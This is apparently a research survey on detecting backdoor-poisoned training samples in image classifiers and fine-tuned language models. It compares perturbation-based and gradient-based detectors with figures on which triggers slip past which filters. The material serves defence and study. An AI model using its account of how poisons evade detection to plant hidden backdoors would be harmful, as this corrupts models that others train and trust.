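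The perturbation multiplies each weight $\theta_j$ by $1 + \delta_j$, where $\delta_j$ can be at most $\varepsilon$ in either direction. For a small $\varepsilon$, the largest possible rise in loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon \sum_j |\theta_j\, g_j|$$

where $g_j$ is the $j$-th entry of the parameter gradient. At this scale, the measurement reflects how long the gradient is, not how much it changes. For larger $\varepsilon$, curvature with respect to the weights matters too. Neither is the sensitivity of the gradient to the input, which is what the stability test would need.

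The defence built on this finding locates the most fragile channels (groups of weights that each produce one output of a layer) and resets them to their pre-fine-tuning values. For captioning, it reduced the success rates of six attacks from more than 90% to less than 2% on both LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL. This is only partial evidence that fragility marks the backdoor, because on LLaVA-1.5 a random baseline did as well against the BadNets attack, reducing its success rate to 0.7%. On Qwen3-VL, the attack's success rate was 53.5% with the random baseline and 0.9% with the full method, so the choice of channels mattered there.

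This kind of signal compares models with each other on the same clean samples, whereas the stability test has to compare samples within one model. Like the spike in Granziol and Flynn's linear model, even a perfect signal of this kind could reveal a backdoor without helping the defender decide which training samples to delete.

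## Evidence that poisoned samples are less sensitive to perturbation

An attacker needs a backdoor to work reliably. For example, a Post-it meant to make a model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign has to work on any road and in any light. A model that has learned such a trigger gives it more weight than the rest of the picture, so changing the rest of the picture hardly affects the prediction. Several detectors therefore flag the samples whose predictions change least, which is the opposite of what the stability test would do.

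This evidence is the main objection to the hypothesis. These detectors measure predictions, probabilities or losses, not changes in gradients, so the evidence doesn't directly refute it. But a defender who flags the wrong end of the ranking will discard clean samples and keep poisoned ones.

### STRIP

The idea goes back to Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, who wanted to catch triggered images as they arrived at a model already in use. Their method has four steps:

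1. Make $N$ copies of the incoming image.
2. Blend each copy with a different clean image, drawn at random from a small trusted set.
3. Run the blends through the model and average the entropy of its class probabilities.
4. Flag the image if the average is below a threshold.

Writing $p_i^{(n)}$ for the probability of class $i$ on the $n$-th blend, the score is

$$\mathbb{H} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i p_i^{(n)} \log_2 p_i^{(n)}$$

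It is zero if the model is certain about every blend. In one example, Gao and colleagues put a small square in the corner of a handwritten 8 and blended it with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The backdoored model read all four blends as 7, the attacker's class. Without the square, its answers varied. (Strictly, the formula measures how unsure the model is about each blend, not whether the blends get the same answer. The two usually go together because a blend of two clean images is ambiguous.)

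The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone, for example at the entropy that 1% of them fall below. With 100 blends per image and a false positive rate of 0.5%, the method caught all 2,000 triggered test images for each trigger on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs. For one CIFAR-10 trigger, the highest entropy of any triggered image was below 0.00000001, and the lowest of any clean image was 0.029. The method did worse with the corner square on handwritten digits, missing 1.85% of triggered images at a false positive rate of 1%. Gao (2019) extended the approach to text and audio, where it missed 1.1% of triggered text samples and 3.55% of triggered audio samples at a false positive rate of 3%.

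STRIP has trouble with triggers that work only on certain classes, because such a trigger depends on the rest of the image, which blending changes. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model whose trigger succeeded 98.2% of the time on seven chosen classes, but only 19.7% of the time on ships and 12.4% on trucks. Triggered images still had a different spread of entropies from clean ones, but a defender would need examples of triggered images to use this difference.

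### Gaussian noise

Blending in a second photograph is a drastic change. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, used random noise instead, as the stability test would, and applied it to training samples. They first train a model on the suspect data. Their score, randomized probability perturbation, is the average of the largest change in any class's probability when Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ is added:

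$$\Delta P(x) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\,\|p(x) - p(x+\epsilon)\|_\infty$$

If noise lowers the probability of "cat" from 0.95 to 0.60 and no other class changes by more, that noisy copy contributes 0.35 to the image's score. Three noisy copies per image were enough. The method flags images that score below a threshold, set at roughly the bottom 5% of scores from 100 verified clean samples.

Lin and colleagues were particularly interested in imbalanced datasets, where some classes are far larger than others. They tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, each with an attack success rate above 90%, and ran STRIP on the same data. The table gives recall followed by the false positive rate, both in percent. In the 200:1 column, one class is 200 times as large as each of the other nine.

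| Attack | RPP, balanced | RPP, 200:1 | STRIP, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 98.5 / 5.9 | 83.3 / 14.3 | 98.5 / 10.3 |
| Blend (faint picture over the whole image) | 98.8 / 6.1 | 75.5 / 19.8 | 84.4 / 15.6 |
| WaNet (slight warping of the image) | 93.7 / 6.5 | 56.8 / 23.3 | 13.3 / 29.9 |
| SIG (faint stripes, correct label) | 98.5 / 3.2 | 50.5 / 9.1 | 94.3 / 22.1 |
| Sleeper Agent (optimised, correct label) | 95.0 / 16.2 | 69.7 / 3.8 | 22.6 / 16.1 |
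| Narcissus (optimised, correct label) | 96.1 / 19.6 | 56.7 / 23.2 | 0.0 / 0.8 |

On balanced data, poisoned samples were more stable than clean ones for every attack, including the two optimised ones. The Sleeper Agent figure is harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues define a poison as an image with the trigger stamped on it, but Souri and colleagues' training images don't contain the trigger.

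Severe class imbalance also narrows the gap, by making clean samples less sensitive. The model leans towards the large class, so it probably still assigns many clean images to that class after noise is added. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the threshold fell from about 0.5 on balanced data to about 0.001 at 200:1. A score that counts as very stable on one dataset can therefore count as very unstable on another.

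The method's theory limits the false positive rate to about 6% with these settings, but two of the balanced results are above 16%. Chance can't easily explain the gap, because the standard deviation between sets of 100 clean samples is only 2.3 percentage points. The theory assumes that clean suspect samples and verified samples have scores from the same distribution. But the model has trained only on the suspect samples, which may make even the clean ones look too stable. Lin and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

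Their noise was also very strong. It had a standard deviation of 1 for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, for a total length of about 55, while the triggers in their main BadNets tests needed a length of only 0.8. This noise cut the success of a BadNets trigger from 100% to 77.4% on balanced data. The trigger still worked often enough for the poisons to look stable compared with clean images, whose predictions changed even more. Detection of BadNets poisons varied by less than 20% for noise between 0.1 and 3.0, but even 0.1 is far above the 0.001 that Garg and colleagues used to measure curvature.

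### The certificate

Lin and colleagues also offer a certificate, meaning a condition that is supposed to guarantee detection. It requires the trigger $\delta$ to be long enough:

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \sigma\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p - \zeta) - \Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\Big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, and $p$ is the probability the model gives the attacker's class when the trigger is present. The limit $\bar p_t$ caps the chance that noise alone pushes the clean image into that class. The quantity $\zeta$ is an upper bound on the poison's score, and in practice it is set to the detection threshold. With $\sigma = 1$, $p = 0.99$, $\zeta = 0.5$ and $\bar p_t = 0.1$, the trigger's length must be at least 1.26.

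The proof doesn't establish this guarantee. It assumes that the poison's score is at most $\zeta$, meaning that the test has already caught it, and deduces that the trigger must have at least the stated length. This shows that the test misses shorter triggers, but leaves open whether it catches all longer ones. For example, a long trigger could work exactly as the attacker placed it but fail under any noise. It would meet the length condition, but its score would be high and the test would miss it. The gradient stability hypothesis is about fragile poisons of this kind, and the certificate doesn't rule them out. This gap in the proof doesn't affect the measured recall.

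### Adversarial patches

*Mellivora Capensis* (MeCa; Pu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a perturbation designed to change the prediction. It computes the direction that raises the loss, puts the resulting pattern in a random patch of the image, and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions before and after. On CIFAR-10 with 5% of the data poisoned, predictions for most BadNets and Blend poisons changed less than those for clean samples.

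Clean and poisoned samples still overlapped too much for a threshold to separate them, so MeCa instead picks a few samples whose gradients change a lot, which are probably clean, and makes the model unlearn them. Repeating this produces a model that still responds to the trigger but has lost most of its ability to do its real task. MeCa treats the samples this model gets wrong as clean and trains a new model on them. Across eight attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 74.5% to 0.3%, while accuracy fell from 85.8% to 84.3%. These results are for the whole procedure, so they are only indirect evidence about the stability score.

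Pu and colleagues also prove that, in a kernel model, poisoned samples resist perturbation. But the theorem applies only as the number of poisoned samples approaches the number of clean ones, and they poisoned between 5% and 20% of the data in their experiments.

### Rewriting text

In *Backdoor Samples Detection Based on Perturbation Discrepancy Consistency in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025), Peng, Fu and colleagues found a similar pattern in text, without using a backdoored model at all. Their method, NETE, hides about 10% of the words in a passage and has the language model T5 fill the gaps. GPT-2, which has never seen the poisoned data, then gives a log-probability for the original $x$ and for each of $k$ rewritten versions $\tilde x_j$:

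$$d(x) = \log p(x) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log p(\tilde x_j)$$

After dividing by the spread of the rewritten versions' log-probabilities, NETE flags low values. Results stopped improving at around 50 rewrites.

Peng and colleagues interpret the score as curvature, which is closer to gradient stability than what the image detectors measure. The log-probability is minus the language model's loss on the passage. If the changes average out to zero, the first-order terms cancel, and $d$ is approximately half the trace of the loss's input Hessian. Low scores on backdoored text would then mean that the loss curves less around it.

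But T5's changes are unlikely to average out to zero, because it replaces words with ones that fit the context. If it replaces a rare trigger word such as "cf", the passage probably becomes more likely, which lowers $d$ whatever the curvature is. NETE may therefore be detecting odd writing. On three datasets of reviews, offensive posts and Covid news, its AUROC ranged from 0.65 for rare-word triggers to 0.98 for triggers made by rearranging the syntax. For the syntactic triggers, the log-probability of the original text alone reached 0.95. For reviews rewritten as poetry, NETE reached 0.96 and log-probability alone reached 0.90. An ordinary file path, like the trigger Hu and colleagues used against command-line agents, would be much harder for NETE to detect.

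### Two categories of backdoor

The evidence so far favors flagging the most stable samples, but *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024) found that whether this is right depends on the poisoning attack. Zhao and Wressnegger trained a ResNet-18 on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and ran a five-step adversarial attack on every training image, changing each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. They then separated the images whose loss stayed low from those whose loss became high.

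Their paper gives the size of the high-loss group and the share of poisons in it. The shares of poisoned and clean images in the stable group follow from those figures:

| Attack | Poisons in stable group | Clean images in stable group |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99% | 9% |
| Trojan (optimised patch) | 100% | 15% |
| CLB (patch plus optimised alteration, correct label) | 100% | 11% |
| IAB (pattern that varies between images) | 97% | 8% |
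| Blend | 10% | 10% |
| SSBA (faint pattern that varies between images) | 6% | 10% |
| WaNet | 1% | 15% |

Zhao and Wressnegger call the top four attacks Category A and the rest Category B. For Blend, stability was no better than guessing for identifying poisons. For WaNet, discarding the stable group would remove 15% of the clean images and almost none of the poisons, raising the share of poisons in the remaining data from 10% to 11.5%.

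They attribute the split to how visible the trigger is. An obvious patch creates a strong shortcut to the attacker's class, while a faint pattern spread over the whole image is mixed with ordinary features and easier to disrupt. Their defence discards the stable group, which removes Category A, and then trains adversarially on the rest, which suppresses Category B. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average attack success rate to 3.0%, with an accuracy of 82.9%. With adversarial training alone, all four Category A attacks still succeeded almost every time.

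The category boundary is uncertain because another study with the same architecture, dataset and poisoning rate found no such split. In *Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues counted the steps an adversarial attack needed to change each prediction. Poisoned samples took more steps than clean samples for all six backdoor attacks they tried, and WaNet samples took more than BadNets samples. The two studies ran the adversarial attack differently and probably trained the network for different lengths of time, but neither tested whether those differences affect the result.

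### Explaining the conflict

The data are evidence against the explanation the hypothesis suggests, that fixed triggers are stable and optimised ones are not. Trojan's optimised patch was among the most stable triggers in the Karlsruhe experiment, and Narcissus poisons were more stable than clean images under noise. The hand-designed triggers Blend and WaNet were the least reliable. None of these studies compares a fixed and an optimised trigger of the same size and effect, so differences in the triggers' shape and strength could be masking an effect of optimisation.

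Whether a poison keeps its correct label doesn't explain the conflict either. CLB and SIG keep the correct label and were stable, but dirty-label attacks appear in both Karlsruhe categories. Clean-label poisons should still be stable under almost any mild perturbation, because even if the perturbation disables the trigger, the picture shows the object named by the label. A dirty-label poison is more likely to return to its original class, and Yin and colleagues found that at least 40% of poisons did so once the adversarial attack succeeded. Nobody has tested this reasoning by changing the label and keeping the same trigger.

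There is much better evidence that the type of perturbation matters. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, WaNet poisons were more stable than clean images under noise, but STRIP, which overlays a second photograph, flagged only 13.3% of the poisons compared with 29.9% of clean images. The two tests used different scores but the same dataset and attack. The second photograph may well hide WaNet's subtle warp, while noise leaves more of it intact.

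The evidence does not consistently show that poisons resist noise and break under geometric transformations, although they did break under rotation in Chen and colleagues' work. When Zhao and Wressnegger replaced the adversarial attack with random image transformations, 89% of BadNets poisons and 81% of clean images fell in the stable group. For WaNet, 62% of poisons and 83% of clean images did. Pu and colleagues reran Chen and colleagues' defence on CIFAR-10, with different settings and half the poisoning rate. It stopped BadNets and WaNet, but Blend still succeeded 98.5% of the time.

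A more accurate rule is that a poison is stable if the perturbation leaves its trigger working. The edge-deletion experiments on graphs also fit this rule, and it may explain some of the disagreement over Blend. Zhao and Wressnegger overlaid the picture at 10% opacity, whereas Lin and colleagues and Pu and colleagues used 20%, and a fainter trigger should be easier to disrupt. However, this compares results across papers, and nobody varied the opacity alone.

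The scoring model also matters. Lin and colleagues scored BadNets poisons at three points in training. As the attack success rate rose from 82.9% to 98.8%, recall rose from 88.1% to 98.5%. Even the earliest checkpoint had largely learned the backdoor, so the experiment doesn't show how a clean model would behave. In principle, a clean model hasn't learned to respond to the trigger, so its predictions for poisoned images should be about as stable as for any others. The gradient of a dirty-label poison could even be unusually stable, as in the logistic example.

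### From stable outputs to gradients

How far this evidence applies to gradients can only be inferred. Yin and colleagues say that poisoned samples usually have smaller input gradients than clean ones, and they use this to improve their score, but a small gradient isn't necessarily stable under perturbation.

Suppose noise lowers a ten-class model's probability for a poison's label from 0.9999 to 0.999, and for a clean sample's label from 0.95 to 0.80, with the other classes sharing the remainder equally. If the features stay the same, the last-layer gradient changes only through the prediction error:

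| Measure | Poisoned sample | Clean sample |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change in a probability | 0.0009 | 0.15 |
| Absolute change in the error's length | 0.0009 | 0.16 |
| Relative change in the error's length | 900% | 300% |
| Cosine between the errors | 1 | 1 |

The poisoned sample is much more stable than the clean one by the first two measures but three times less stable by the relative measure. The cosine doesn't distinguish them. So a detector that flags stable outputs and a test that flags unstable gradients could both correctly flag the same poisoned sample, provided the gradient test uses a relative score. But the example shows only that a reversal is possible, because the clean sample would have been less stable by the relative measure too if its probability had started at 0.99. No study described here measured both output stability and gradient stability on the same samples.

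### Choosing which tail to flag

Before choosing, a defender needs to know whether the scoring model has learned the backdoor, whether the trigger still works after the perturbation, and whether the score is absolute or relative. The defender chooses the type of score and has some control over the model, but can't check whether the trigger still works without knowing what it is.

When the score is absolute, the noise is mild and the scoring model is backdoored, the evidence from model outputs favours flagging the samples that change least. If the perturbation is likely to destroy the trigger, as edge deletion did, it is better to flag the samples that change most. There is no comparable evidence for relative scores or for the cosine. Flagging samples at both ends, with each threshold set to catch 5% of clean samples, avoids the choice but raises the false positive rate to 10%.

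A defender could also stamp known triggers on some verified images, add them to the suspect data before training the scoring model, and see where they rank. This would show which end of the ranking to search for those triggers, but not necessarily for the attacker's. In the Karlsruhe experiment, a trial with a BadNets patch would have led the defender to search the stable end, where there were almost no WaNet poisons.

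## What gradients show without perturbing the input

A stability test first computes each sample's gradient at the original input. Several detectors look for poisons using only that gradient. They need about a tenth as many gradient computations as a test with ten perturbations, and they have published recall and false positive rates, which the stability test lacks. The defender also doesn't have to guess how a perturbation affects an unknown trigger. Perturbing the input is therefore worthwhile only if the extra gradients expose poisons that the first one doesn't.

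### A signal shared by input gradients

The oldest of these detectors, *Poison as a Cure*, uses the input gradient. It assumes that a backdoored network contains neurons that respond only to the trigger and have unusually large weights. The input gradient of a poisoned image should then be large at the trigger's position. But individual input gradients were too noisy to show this, so the method pools all samples with the same label.

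It treats each input gradient $z$ as $\theta\mu + g$, where $\mu$ is the trigger's signal, $\theta$ is 1 for a poisoned sample and 0 for a clean one, and $g$ is random noise with variance $\eta$ in every entry. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, then

$$\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = \varepsilon\,\mu\mu^\top + \eta I$$

This matrix has the eigenvalue $\varepsilon\|\mu\|^2 + \eta$ along $\mu$ and $\eta$ in every other direction, so its top eigenvector is the signal.

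For example, suppose a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images and 500 poisoned ones, and the signal is five times as long as the typical noise in a single entry. Because all 3,072 entries contain noise, two poisons' gradients have a cosine of only about 0.008, which is too small for a direct comparison to be useful. But the eigenvalue along $\mu$ is 3.3 times as large as the others, and each poison lies five standard deviations from the clean average in that direction.

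The full method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data and compute every sample's input gradient.
2. Find the top eigenvector for each class and project the gradients onto it.
3. Fit two clusters to the projections. The class whose clusters are furthest apart is the attacker's target.
4. Recompute the gradients for that class using each of the other labels, and keep the label that gives the suspected poisons the largest projections. This is the class the poisons came from.
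5. Relabel the samples in the poisoned cluster as that class. Then retrain the model on a dataset that includes them, along with images from the other classes with the extracted signal added, so that the model stops linking the signal to the target class.

The experiments used nine pairs of CIFAR-10 classes and two kinds of unoptimised trigger. One was a faint overlay of a random photograph from another dataset, and the other was a single pixel with a random colour and position. The method identified the target class in all 18 cases. Its recall ranged from 84.4% to 100% and its false positive rate from 0.1% to 3.2%. An older method that clusters hidden-layer activations had a recall as low as 6.4% on the same data.

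Step 4 also gives the defender some information about curvature. Averaging $zz^\top$ for one image over labels drawn from the model's own predicted probabilities gives $G^\top(\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top)G$, the first term of the input Hessian. This may explain why Granziol and Flynn also saw the trigger in a top eigenvector, even though they used second derivatives.

An eigenvalue stands out only if the poisons share one signal. If each poison were altered differently, the term $\varepsilon\mu\mu^\top$ would split into hundreds of small terms. Gradient-matching poisons, the triggerless kind that Geiping and colleagues introduced, do differ in this way.

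### Isolated poisons

For those poisons, Yang and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern. Early in training, the gradients of the effective poisons (the few that make the attack work) move away from the rest of their class and from each other. Each poison started as a different photograph, so their gradients move towards the target's gradient along different paths. The gradients of ineffective poisons become more alike and form larger clusters.

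Gradients that point in mostly different directions can still add up to push a model in one direction. Suppose 40 poisoned samples each have a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's gradient, and the remaining components of their gradients are orthogonal to each other. The sum of the 40 gradients has length 4 along the target's gradient and about 6.3 perpendicular to it, so its cosine with the target's gradient is 0.54.

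Yang and colleagues' filter, EPIC, uses the activation gradient at the input to the last layer as a substitute for the parameter gradient, which takes more computation. After 10 to 30 ordinary passes through the data, it picks central samples, called medoids, in each class so that every sample is close to at least one medoid. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data. EPIC then assigns each sample to its nearest medoid and drops any medoid that has no other sample assigned to it. It repeats this every few passes.

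EPIC reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 45% to 1% and lowered accuracy by 4.7 percentage points. It reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agent, a hidden-trigger attack by Souri and colleagues, from 78.5% to 11.6% and lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

EPIC did much worse at finding poisons. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, retested it on CIFAR-10 with 500 gradient-matching poisons and a network trained from scratch. EPIC discarded 39% to 40% of the images but fewer than 60 of the poisons, whereas discarding the same number of images at random would have removed about 195. Even so, the attack's success rate fell from 75–100% to 5–10%.

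Yang and colleagues' account explains both results. A filter that drops isolated samples removes the few effective poisons and keeps the other poisons, which form clusters. In transfer learning, where most poisons are effective, EPIC found 374 to 481 of the 500 poisons while discarding about 18% of the images.

### Angles within a class

Most backdoor attacks use a common trigger, and Yuan and colleagues have some of the best published results against these attacks. They take the activation gradient from a model that has already learned the backdoor. Such a model puts real cats and triggered dogs in the same class but recognises them by different features, so their activation gradients point in different directions.

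The AGPD method has three stages. The first computes the angle at every layer between each sample's gradient and the gradient of a verified clean sample from the same class.

The second stage looks for the attacker's target class, whose gradients should be the most dispersed. It finds the sample furthest in angle from the clean reference, then measures how much each sample's cosine changes when that far sample replaces the reference:

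$$\rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\cos\theta_i^{\text{ref}} - \cos\theta_i^{\text{far}}\big)^2}$$

In a clean class, a typical sample might have a cosine of 0.95 with the reference and 0.90 with the far sample, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.05. In a class that is half poisoned, clean samples might have a cosine of 0.95 with the reference and 0 with the far sample, and poisoned samples the reverse, which gives a $\rho$ of about 0.95. AGPD picks the layer at which one class stands out most from the others. If no class stands out, it uses a fixed cutoff of 0.3, which is necessary for attacks that target every class.

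The third stage scores each sample in the target class by its closeness to the reference:

$$s_i = \frac{1 - \cos\theta_i^{\text{far}}}{(1 - \cos\theta_i^{\text{far}}) + (1 - \cos\theta_i^{\text{ref}})}$$

In the example, the clean samples score 0.95 and the poisoned samples score just under 0.05, the threshold for removal. AGPD then finds a new far sample among those that remain and repeats the process. It continues until the class is empty, then goes back to the round at which the score distribution had settled.

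Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, average recall was 96.7% and the average false positive rate was 0.17%. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the averages over eight attacks were 99.9% and 0.14%. STRIP, which perturbs the image and measures the prediction, averaged 51.2% recall and a 10.7% false positive rate on the same CIFAR-10 attacks. Most of these tests used a 10% poisoning rate, so about half the target class was poisoned, which makes dispersion easy to see. But recall was still around 90% for most attacks when only 0.5% of the data was poisoned.

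One of the 12 triggers is an optimised perturbation that works on most images, and AGPD found 99.8% of the samples poisoned with it. So an optimised trigger can be easy to detect from a single gradient, whether or not that gradient is stable. If the trigger still works under mild noise, these gradients probably remain far from the clean ones and are not especially sensitive to the noise.

AGPD relies on the poisons differing strongly from the clean members of their class. Yuan and colleagues tested this by blending a faint trigger into images that already belonged to the target class. At 30% opacity, the attack succeeded 88.3% of the time and the standard method found none of the poisons. When they used the 200 furthest samples instead of one, the method found almost all the poisons, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. They did not test gradient-matching poisons or Sleeper Agent.

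### Gradients in language models

The two main detectors for fine-tuning data use the gradient with respect to the language model's output matrix. They compute it on the pretrained model, before any training on the suspect data, so the model hasn't learned the backdoor.

In *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2024) apply a discrete cosine transform to each sample's gradient and keep the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies. They reduce the result to 32 numbers, split the samples into two clusters by cosine similarity, and discard the smaller cluster. They report recall and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of nearly 100%.

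A complete cosine transform only rotates the gradients, so it doesn't change the angle between them. Any benefit must come from discarding the high frequencies, which amounts to smoothing the gradient over tokens with neighbouring positions in the vocabulary. The order of the vocabulary is largely arbitrary, so it isn't obvious why smoothing should help. The clustering also assumes that some samples are poisoned and that they are in the minority.

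*GradSentry* (May 2026) avoids clustering by scoring each sample separately. For a text with $T$ tokens to predict, the gradient of the output matrix is

$$G = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^\top$$

where $p_t$ holds the predicted probabilities for token $t$, $e_{y_t}$ is 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere, and $h_t$ holds the final activations. The method takes the top-left corner of this matrix, an eighth of the rows and an eighth of the columns, and computes its 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$. These measure how much of the gradient lies in each of its main directions. The score is their normalised entropy:

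$$\bar H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j, \qquad q_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_l \sigma_l}$$

The score is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread evenly over 16 directions. If each singular value is half the one before, the score is 0.5, and if each is four-fifths of the one before, it is about 0.85. The method flags scores above a threshold, which is set at the lowest point between the two peaks in the score distribution, or at 0.7 if there aren't two clear peaks.

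The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets. The triggers were three kinds of inserted words or sentences and a biblical writing style, all of them fixed. The table compares the two detectors using figures from the GradSentry paper. 10% of the data was poisoned unless the table gives another rate.

| Measure | Wu and colleagues | *GradSentry* |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 88.5–100% | 100% |
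| F1 on WebQA | 93.9–94.6% | 69.7–73.4% |
| F1 on the other three datasets | 99.2–100% | 97.4–99.9% |
| Average F1, over 50% poisoned | 50% or less | 98.8% |
| Samples kept when none are poisoned, average | 79.4% | 97.2% |
| Samples kept when none are poisoned, WebQA | 52.5% | 89.4% |

GradSentry found every poisoned sample at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%. At rates of 5% or less, its average F1 was 82.4%. Because recall was 100%, that means about 30% of flagged samples were clean. On WebQA, more than 40% of flagged samples were clean even at a 10% poisoning rate. Results also depended on which layer the gradients came from, and with some middle layers the automatic threshold flagged nearly the whole dataset.

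According to the paper, a poisoned sample's gradient spreads over more directions because the model has to learn both the ordinary task and the link between trigger and response. But the formula for $G$ suggests a simpler explanation, which is the length of the answer. A sum of $T$ terms of this form has at most $T$ non-zero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, an answer of six tokens can't score above $\log 6/\log 16$, or 0.65. All four attacks add the same sentence to the correct answer, inviting the user to click on a link, and the longer answer can score higher. GradSentry may therefore be detecting long answers in datasets where most answers are short. A comparison with clean answers of the same length would show how much of the effect is due to the backdoor.

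The paper also tests an attacker who knows the method and tries to make poisoned gradients look ordinary. This attacker adds harmless text to the question and reuses part of the correct answer. Recall stayed at 100% on all four datasets, but the attacker kept the appended sentence, so this test doesn't address answer length either.

Scoring takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per sample, or 17 to 42 minutes for 50,000 samples. A stability test with ten perturbations would take about 3 to 8 hours if each perturbed gradient took as long.

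### Agreement and stability

The methods for shared triggers rely on agreement between the gradients of different poisons. In August 2026, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, gave a reason to expect it. The trigger is the same in every poisoned image, so each one pushes the model in a similar direction, and the pushes add up:

$$\sum_{x \in \text{poisons}} \nabla_z L(x) \approx N g_{\text{trigger}}$$

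Here $z$ is the model's class scores, $N$ is the number of poisons in the batch, and $g_{\text{trigger}}$ is the part their gradients share. Clean images are more varied, so their gradients partly cancel. If the parts that differ are unrelated, their sum grows only with the square root of $N$, while the sum of the shared parts grows in proportion to $N$.

Zhu and colleagues added a shallow branch alongside a 16-layer network and compared the gradients of the loss with respect to each branch's class scores. Before training, the two gradients had the same length. Within six passes through the data, the gradient for poisoned samples was more than 20 times as long in the shallow branch as in the deep one for BadNets, and more than 1,000 times as long for two clean-label attacks. For clean samples, the ratio stayed near 1. A trigger is evidently easy for a shallow network to learn, as we would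 expect if its gradients add up across poisoned samples. But the experiment doesn't show that they do, because it compared two branches on the same sample and didn't measure agreement between samples.

Even perfect agreement between poisoned samples' gradients wouldn't show whether those gradients are stable under perturbation. Suppose two poisoned samples have gradients (3, 0.5) and (3, −0.5), where the first number is the trigger's contribution. Their cosine similarity is 0.95. If noise leaves the trigger working and reduces the 3 to 2.9, both gradients are almost perfectly stable. If the noise disables the trigger and reduces the 3 to 0.3, each gradient's cosine similarity with its original falls to 0.65, and the similarity between the two samples' gradients falls to −0.47. The original gradients are identical in both cases, so no method that uses only those gradients can distinguish the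 cases.

Perturbation therefore provides extra information, which may or may not help find poisons. For shared triggers, AGPD's results leave little room for improvement.

### A yardstick for optimised poisons

There is more room with optimised clean-label poisons, the kind the stability hypothesis is about. The strongest recent results come from Han and colleagues (October 2026), whose method, SAGE, uses no gradients when it scores samples. The defender first verifies a few training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments there were 22, two clean images from each of the ten classes and two confirmed poisons. A network trained on CIFAR-100 then turns each image into a list of features, and the method scores image $i$ by its similarity to the verified ones:

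$$\hat g_i = \frac{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, \mathrm{sim}_{ij})\, g_j}{\sum_j \exp(\tau\, \mathrm{sim}_{ij})}$$

Here $g_j$ is 1 for a verified poison and 0 for a verified clean image, $\mathrm{sim}_{ij}$ is the cosine between the features of images $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ sets how much the closest matches count. The method removes images that score 0.5 or more. Training the feature network takes half an hour and is done once. Scoring 50,000 images then takes four minutes.

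Han and colleagues tested three triggerless attacks at three strengths, with 500 poisons each time. In every setting, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average while removing 1.5% to 2.0% of the training set. Between 35% and 51% of the removed images were clean, which is a false positive rate of 0.6% to 1.0%. The table shows the results for gradient matching with alterations of up to 16 brightness levels. Deep k-NN flags images whose label differs from that of most of their nearest neighbours, and Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean.

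| Defence | Poisons removed | Images removed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Han and colleagues | 480 | 897 | 5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,174 | 5% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 225 | 10% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 1,000 | 40% |

The attack success figures are less reliable than the counts. Accuracy was about five percentage points lower with Deep k-NN than with no defence, even though Deep k-NN removed less than 0.5% of the images. The defended and undefended runs probably differed in some way besides the removals, and that difference could also have weakened the attack.

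Gradient-matching poisons have no trigger and their alterations differ, but SAGE's recall shows that they lie close together in the features of an unrelated network, so SAGE can find almost all of them from two examples. This doesn't always hold. Against another triggerless attack on Tiny ImageNet, SAGE found only 126 of 250 poisons, though the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%.

It was less effective against clean-label backdoors, which poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. It cut the success rate of Narcissus, which uses an optimised trigger, from 91% to 13%. Three other attacks used fixed triggers but chose which images to poison, and their success rates fell from 90–94% to 27–46%. One competing defence reduced all three to about 10% or less, but it removed so much data that the model's accuracy was only 46–55%.

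### What a stability test would have to beat

A stability test would need at least 96% recall at a false positive rate of about 1% to match SAGE on triggerless CIFAR-10 poisons. But SAGE needs two confirmed poisons, so a defender who has never caught one can't use it. A stability test needs none, so it is fairer to compare it with the other three methods in the table, which also need none. None of the three found more than 12% of the gradient-matching poisons at any strength. A stability test that found half of them would be a real advance, even if it also discarded 5% of the clean images.

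The perturbation test could also be useful against clean-label backdoors, since SAGE left up to 46% of attacks working. For ordinary dirty-label triggers in images, AGPD already reaches 97% recall at a false positive rate of 0.17%, and the test seems unlikely to improve on that.

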